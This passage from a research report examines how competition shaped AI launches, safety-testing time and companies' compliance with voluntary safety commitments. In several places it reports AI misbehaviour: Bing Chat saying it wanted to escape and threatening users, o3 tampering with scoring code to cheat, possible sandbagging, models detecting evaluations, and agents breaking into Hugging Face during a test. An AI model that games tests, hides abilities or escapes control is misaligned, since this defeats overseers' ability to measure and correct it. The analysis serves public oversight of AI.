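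Within days, Bing Chat told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him, Fortune (2023) reported. It threatened other users. Microsoft found that the chatbot went wrong mostly in long conversations and restricted people to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within a week Microsoft had loosened the limits slightly and, according to Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023), was bringing the chatbot to phones. In early March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time, so it does not seem to have lost many users over the episode.

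An advertisement for Google's Bard contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting mainly to signs that Google had fallen behind, rather than to a careless release. If so, the loss would have pushed the company to hurry.

### What the review bodies knew and approved

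Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft said the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them, and had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

*The Optimist* (2025), by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft ran Bing's tests of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), a summary of Hagey's account, adds that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

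Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. In June 2024 a spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied to The New York Times that the tests had involved GPT-4. He later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft therefore no longer disputes the central allegation. The board did review GPT-4 before its full release.

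OpenAI's directors knew even less about ChatGPT. Several of them testified about this in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Elizabeth Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Toner had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Shivon Zilis, also a director in 2022, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

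These witnesses had reasons to be critical. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned, and Zilis has children with Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But the witnesses' accounts agree on whether the directors had known about ChatGPT, and the verdict did not depend on that question. OpenAI's best defence is that ChatGPT was a new interface for a model already on sale, which a board would not normally need to approve.

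That defence does not cover the Indian tests. They became one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner, testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, addressed a separate allegation that Altman had skipped the safety review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He argued that if Altman had done so, a board could not accept it, even if the model proved safe. Toner and McCauley argued in a 2024 article for The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

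Google launched Bard despite objections from staff responsible for reviewing its risks. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar" and "worse than useless", and that Jen Gennai, the head of AI governance, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team, who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had corrected some of the evaluation's assumptions and that senior executives had made the decision together. They had agreed on a limited, experimental launch with warnings to users. Her explanation is reasonable for a chatbot whose main fault was inaccuracy, but the executives were also trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

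### Anthropic's delay as a costly signal

Whether one company's restraint can influence others depends partly on whether they believe it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it fails to follow through. They matter because people discount statements from someone they know has a reason to mislead them, as Kai Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

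Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn some of them back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

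Suppose that a company gains b if others believe it is careful, and that a delay costs a careful company C₁ and a careless one C₂. The delay is convincing when

C₁ < b < C₂,

because only a careful company would then find it worthwhile. C₁ can be the smaller number because a careful company also values the harm it avoids.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover. They thought the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. OpenAI had also signaled a commitment to safety by publishing a detailed system card with GPT-4, but they thought the excitement over ChatGPT had overshadowed that signal. Altman objected to the comparison when the paper appeared in October 2023, a few weeks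 before Toner and other directors dismissed him. Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gave her inside knowledge, but it also meant she was not a neutral judge of the two companies.

Anthropic's delay seems to have slowed nobody down. ChatGPT came out anyway, and if Hao and Warzel are right, rumours about Anthropic's work helped to bring it forward. In 2022 hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that it had a model to withhold, so b in the inequality was close to zero. That makes it less likely that Anthropic waited in order to impress people, but it also means that rivals had no visible restraint to copy. The case is therefore a poor test of the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals slow down when one company credibly does so.

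The commercial cost of the delay is also hard to estimate. Anthropic was a small company without a consumer product, and it might not have been able to serve millions of users in 2022. ChatGPT still has far more users than Claude, which suggests that launching first helped greatly with consumers, but Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue by selling to businesses. Anthropic's delay ended once OpenAI had released a comparable product, so its length depended on when OpenAI launched. This was consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for waiting, since releasing Claude could no longer do much to start a race that was already under way.

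### Whether rivalry set the dates

Google offers the clearest evidence that competition sped up releases. It already had the technology and an established reason to hold it back, but within weeks of ChatGPT's success it had changed its review process and announced Bard, which had not become much more reliable in that time. The announcement came the day before Microsoft's event, which is unlikely to have been a coincidence.

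For Microsoft the evidence is strong but less complete, because work on the new Bing had started before ChatGPT. Rivalry better explains why Microsoft did not follow OpenAI's advice to wait. In early 2023 the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in an email quoted by The New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He thought the first company with a product would win in the long run, and that its lead could be a matter of weeks. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that companies will take less care when they believe this, whether or not it is true.

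OpenAI seems to have chosen ChatGPT's release date with Anthropic in mind, though the underlying model was already in use. But it held GPT-4, a much more capable model, for about seven months after training, far longer than it spent testing several later models. During that time it had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities and asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce this effect. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months.

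This fits the prediction that companies that are behind take more risks, since Microsoft was far behind Google in search and Google was behind OpenAI in chatbots. But the evidence is weak, because GPT-4 was also more dangerous than its predecessors, which would have justified longer testing in any market. There was also no settled standard for how long that testing should take. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* (2023) pointed out that the American government's standards institute had published its voluntary framework for managing AI risks only in January 2023.

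### What early release taught

Developers learned from how the public used their chatbots. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), users soon showed that they could trick ChatGPT into doing what its designers had tried to prevent, although the results were rarely alarming in themselves. After Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft said that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment and that very long conversations could confuse it. It then limited the length of conversations, which fixed the worst of the problem.

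But Microsoft could have learned much of this earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) showed from users' complaints that testers in India had met similar behaviour in November 2022. The small trial exposed the fault, as iterative deployment is supposed to, but this was of little use because Microsoft still launched a chatbot with the same fault to a much larger audience.

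Private testing revealed the more dangerous abilities. Before GPT-4's public release, experts chosen by OpenAI found that early versions would help with some harmful requests, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse many of them. For abilities like these, private testing is safer and more informative than waiting for someone to misuse a model, because successful misuse may never become known. But private tests can't find everything. Toner, a critic of OpenAI, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. The lack of a clear-cut test is a reason to be cautious, but also to want some experience of real use.

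Society also learned from these releases. By the spring of 2023, schools, employers and legislators were dealing with language models that few of them had heard of six months earlier. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Microsoft might have been right to launch Bing Chat if AI can only fulfil its promise when developers build it together with society. It also noted that Microsoft's own principles called for a well-prepared society and clear guidelines, neither of which existed yet.

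The release that gave the public this warning also sped up the race. ChatGPT's success drew money and staff into AI and led Google to shorten its reviews, which left less time to use whatever people had learned. Altman's point about spare chips does not help much here, because companies responded to the demand by buying far more chips. If OpenAI had waited, another developer might have set off the same rush a few months later, perhaps with a stronger model.

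## GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2: launch dates and testing time

When OpenAI was testing GPT-4 in late 2022, no rival had released a comparable model, and the tests took about six months. Its later models faced much closer competition, and journalists reported far shorter testing for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025. The question about GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was whether a rival's success had led OpenAI to launch it earlier. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI and its outside evaluators have confirmed parts of it.

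### GPT-4o: one week of tests

OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the evaluations. Testers fitted them into one week despite complaints from employees, according to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted in 2024. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three people complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe.

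OpenAI did not dispute that the tests took a week. A representative of its preparedness team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The representative said the team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it also agreed on a fallback plan with senior executives: if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore still change which version the public got, but the plan also let OpenAI keep its launch date whatever the results. The team had to warn the advisers who would review the results that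 they would have little time.

None of the Post's sources claimed that testers had missed a dangerous ability, and employees had expected the model to pass. The sources blamed the launch date, but the Post did not link that date to any rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint supports the idea that commercial pressure affected safety work, but does not show how much of that pressure came from competitors.

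Outsiders could not check the results for some time. METR, a non-profit evaluator, published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August, almost three months after the launch, according to a list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

### o3: days compared with months

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI released o3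 and a smaller model, o4-mini, five days after the Financial Times report.

OpenAI answered that automation let it do more testing in less time. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that it had tested the models throughout training and then run a final automated round on the versions it was about to launch. Some of these tests would be impractical to run by hand. In one, OpenAI ran each model 16 times on more than 100 hacking challenges.

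Automation speeds up running and marking tests, but it does less to show whether they bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI acknowledged that its results were a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better prompts, extra training or software tools might reveal more. Finding these improvements usually takes skilled people time, and a deadline may not leave them enough.

The system card also contains the best evidence of how long an outside evaluator had to test the models. METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days", much shorter than the months reported for GPT-4 but longer than the shortest periods in the Financial Times account. Outside assessors between them received both early versions and the final candidates, but METR evaluated earlier versions. OpenAI shared only some of its test results with METR.

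METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts, usually by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the work. In 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, it successfully tampered with the code that measured its speed. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. It thought that detecting sandbagging reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also warned that testing a fully trained model can give only limited assurance that it is safe.

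The public evidence supports a large reduction in testing time for at least some testers, but not a specific percentage. The six months covered OpenAI's whole testing programme for GPT-4, while the 15 days covered one evaluator's work on o3, so calculating a cut of more than 90% from these figures would be misleading.

The reduction fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that developers take less care as their lead shrinks. OpenAI was well ahead when it tested GPT-4 but had close rivals by 2025. Part of the reduction could have happened without them, though, because GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, while many later models were smaller improvements on models OpenAI had already tested. OpenAI had also built up tests it could reuse.

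### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, appeared to put Google ahead of OpenAI. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Work on advertising and AI agents would be delayed. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI as racing to answer Google.

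Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn also reports OpenAI executives' statement that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that OpenAI had rushed, but the reported contents of the memo support her account. According to Goldman (2025), staff had already been told in the memo to expect a new reasoning model the following week, when GPT-5.2 came out.

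The memo is therefore unlikely to have set the date. OpenAI could still have chosen the date in response to Gemini 3, which had come out about two weeks before the memo. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* includes an unconfirmed account that some employees asked for a delay to improve the model, which suggests that the date was tight. The account does not mention safety tests.

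The episode shows that a rival's release can quickly change what OpenAI's staff and computers work on, but not that OpenAI shortened its safety testing for GPT-5.2. Customers including Zoom and the legal software company Harvey tried the model early for several weeks, but they were testing how useful it was, so that time does not count as safety testing.

METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list of its published evaluations, had no entry for GPT-5.2 by May 2026. However, METR's 19 November report on a closely related model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly covered GPT-5.2 in advance. In it, METR projected the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead and judged that models on that trend would pose little risk of escaping human control. This is a reasonable way to deal with monthly releases, but it would not have covered a model that improved much faster than expected.

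### Evaluators' access after o3

METR's access to OpenAI's models improved after o3, which suggests that competition does not always make testing worse. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators much more access than usual to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called its GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward. It had been able to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming.

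| Model | METR's report | What OpenAI provided | What limited the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Earlier versions and some internal test results | METR could not rule out sandbagging |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The model's reasoning and answers to a checklist | The method needed a lot more work to keep up with more capable models |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | The model's reasoning and assurances about its training | METR did not independently verify the assurances |
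| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | The final version, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and information about internal incidents | The model cheated too often for a reliable measurement |

In July 2026, some other testers told Axios that they now had far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers and soon reach the developer's limit on requests, so they cannot finish a thorough evaluation before the launch. Axios did not name the testers who complained about time or the developers they meant, so their statements do not show that access got worse at any particular company.

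Testing has also become more expensive, because harder tests use more computing power and some require costly material. Chris Canal, the chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

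Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems stem from evaluators' dependence on voluntary access. "You have to stay on their good side," he said of the companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it uses access and computing credit that developers supply. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) wrote that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

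The American government began to arrange its own early access in 2026. A presidential order in June asked developers to submit certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90, according to R&D World. Participation is voluntary, and because 30 days is a maximum, a company could comply while giving the government much less time. People familiar with the process told Fortune (2026) that officials wanted versions as close as possible to the ones companies would launch, and that the arrangement seemed to leave out open-weight models.

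### Why days are a poor measure

The number of days says little about how much testing took place. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of test runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with a small probability p in each run. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, as o3's cheating did, takes about 300 runs to find. Behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000, or three days at 1,000 runs a day and a month at 100. Raising a request limit can therefore help as much as postponing a launch. The calculation assumes that the tester would recognise the behaviour and that the model acts the same way when it is being tested. Chan's warning that models increasingly detect evaluations casts doubt on the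 second assumption.

The amount of work that goes into testing each model also varies, and figures for it are more informative than the start and end dates. In its evaluation of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR reported spending roughly one working day on getting the best performance out of each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It limited each run to eight million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for two of the DeepSeek models and two million for the others. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, though it found only a modest benefit beyond five million.

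Even good access may not produce a clear answer. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Another week with the same tests would have done little to settle how to count the cheating. METR needed tests that were harder to cheat on. It relied partly on other benchmark results in judging that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

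A system card would give a better picture of testing if it reported:

- the hours of expert work and the number of runs for each kind of danger;
- which version the testers examined, and what changed before launch;
- whether they could see the model's reasoning and switch off its safeguards;
- how long decision-makers had to consider the results, and what result would have delayed the launch.

Readers could then tell a short but thorough evaluation from a rushed one, if the developer published the card on time. Calendar time would still matter for work that is hard to speed up, such as running trials with human participants or following up an unexpected result.

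Some evaluators think it is a mistake to concentrate testing in the period just before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Hobbhahn and others therefore want outsiders to test models during training, which would require the kind of continuing access that embedded evaluators have. A launch date would then put less pressure on testing, because much of it would be finished before the company set the date.

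## The White House and Seoul commitments: what was promised and kept

Developers promised governments that they would test their models and publish the results. Seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and 16 companies from several countries agreed to a more demanding set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Checks on whether the companies kept these commitments have relied mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

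### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

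- have their own staff and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking;
- work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests;
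- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises requires a company to withhold a model that fails its tests. The reporting promise is one of the more specific, because it calls for a report on every significant new public release within its scope, but that scope was narrow. The July text applied promises about particular models only to those more powerful overall than any model already released by any company. Read literally, it would never require a report from a company whose new models were less powerful than a competitor's existing one. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model when the eight later signatories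 joined. A company could still release a new model without a report if it already had a stronger one.

Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

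### What the Seoul commitments added

Ten of the Seoul signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The White House commitments contained nothing comparable.

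Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own thresholds, measured the risks and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. It had to explain how outsiders took part in these assessments, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that they did not. It could withhold sensitive details from the public but was supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why, which makes it hard to call a weakened framework a breach.

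There was already reason to doubt that companies would honour such agreements. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

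Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework. A month after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without one, including some that had joined after Seoul. By December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with frameworks and six without. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that covered only part of their commitments. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, including every leading American developer. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in the summer of 2026.

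It is harder to tell whether the frameworks did what the companies had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded soon after the deadline that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 published frameworks and found that a company combining the best practices of all of them would get 54%, three times the median score. It also found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

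### How much the companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. The evidence ran to the end of 2024.

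Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of promises such as "advance privacy", which makes it hard to tell what a company must do.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results varied greatly between promises:

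| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with major social problems | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 1 | 10 |

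The study's abstract gives a lower average for the security of model weights, 17% with 11 companies at zero, though security is the weakest area by either count. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points for security in the abstract's count but all three in the detailed table. The overall average of 53% matches the detailed table, so 23% and ten companies are probably the right figures.

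The high score for identifying AI-generated content is also misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and many of those companies got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this, because it signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and had the six highest scores. Being a large developer with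 an established safety programme therefore seems to matter more than signing early.

Some of the promises also made little sense for some of the companies. A business that mainly builds products on other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. The 53% average is therefore a poor measure of the frontier developers, most of which scored much higher.

### What a disclosure score can show

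A company that protects its weights well but keeps its methods secret gets the same zero as a company that does nothing. If k is the share of indicators that companies really satisfy, and d is the share of those for which they publish evidence, the score is roughly

s = k × d.

A score of 23% for security could mean that companies did only 23% of what they promised, or that they did more and didn't disclose it. Secrecy is a plausible explanation because describing security in detail can help an attacker. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

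Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also had to rely on the companies' descriptions of their own work.

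The reporting promise avoids most of these problems. If a company promises to publish a safety report and doesn't, it has broken its promise, whatever it did in private. Two releases in the spring of 2025, after the period covered by the study's evidence, tested this promise.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card about three weeks later. Outside experts complained that the card had too little detail to judge the model's risks, and Google later published more. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting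 them.

Google's explanation is weak because the White House text has no exception for experimental releases, and members of the public were already using the model. But the text sets no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that it was late rather than in breach. The Seoul text supports critics even less, because it calls for public transparency about how a company carries out its commitments but does not require a report with every launch.

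OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in mid-April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not a frontier model. In May it added the model to ChatGPT and published some safety results on a new web page covering several of its models.

OpenAI had a better case than Google, since it already offered stronger reasoning models and the White House promise did not cover weaker ones. The exemption makes some sense, because a weaker model is less likely to have a new dangerous ability. But a model's danger also depends on its safeguards and how many people use it. Also, a company that decides which of its models count as frontier models can decide when it owes a report.

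In both cases outsiders noticed the missing document within days, and the company published something within weeks. This somewhat supports the prediction that promises last longer when outsiders can see a breach. It is not a strong test, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they break promises that are harder to check.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than the government commitments. Its summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

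Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute counted an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2 and a D as 1, averaged the grades within each area, and then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
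| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
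| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it describes the Index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted every indicator in an area equally, these two would account for only about 3% of the overall score, too little to explain the large gaps between companies.

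The reviewers' judgement matters much more, because they decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded against an absolute standard of adequate safety, on which experts disagree. For example, the low marks for existential safety partly reflect some reviewers' view that the industry's main research methods are inadequate. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that all the reviewers thought a company mediocre or that they were split. Wang and colleagues published the reason for every score, so critics can dispute individual scores.

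Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in both studies, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Index's specific findings are more useful. According to its reviewers, none of the nine companies had run trials of how much its current flagship model could help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. They also found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier pause pledges.

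### Did companies keep only the easy promises?

The reporting promise provides the best evidence that companies kept their promises when doing so was easy or good for business. All 16 signatories published what their models could do, which also helped advertise them, and all except Apple, which did not do so, listed uses they considered inappropriate. Only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Information sharing followed a similar pattern. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let the institute test their models.

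Other results do not fit so well. Rewards for reporting flaws cost these companies little, and publicising them brings in more reports, yet half of the signatories showed no evidence of offering them for flaws in AI. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand the technology, which should also cost little. Protecting model weights is clearly in a developer's commercial interest, but it had the lowest score, probably in part because companies keep their security measures secret. Labelling AI-generated content takes real engineering work, but the companies it applied to scored well on it. Most of them had helped to develop a shared technical standard for labelling, so each could adopt it knowing that its rivals were doing the same.

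The data therefore support only the conclusion that companies readily published information that helped sell their products and were much less likely to publish evidence about dangers. The data do not measure how much work the companies did in private.

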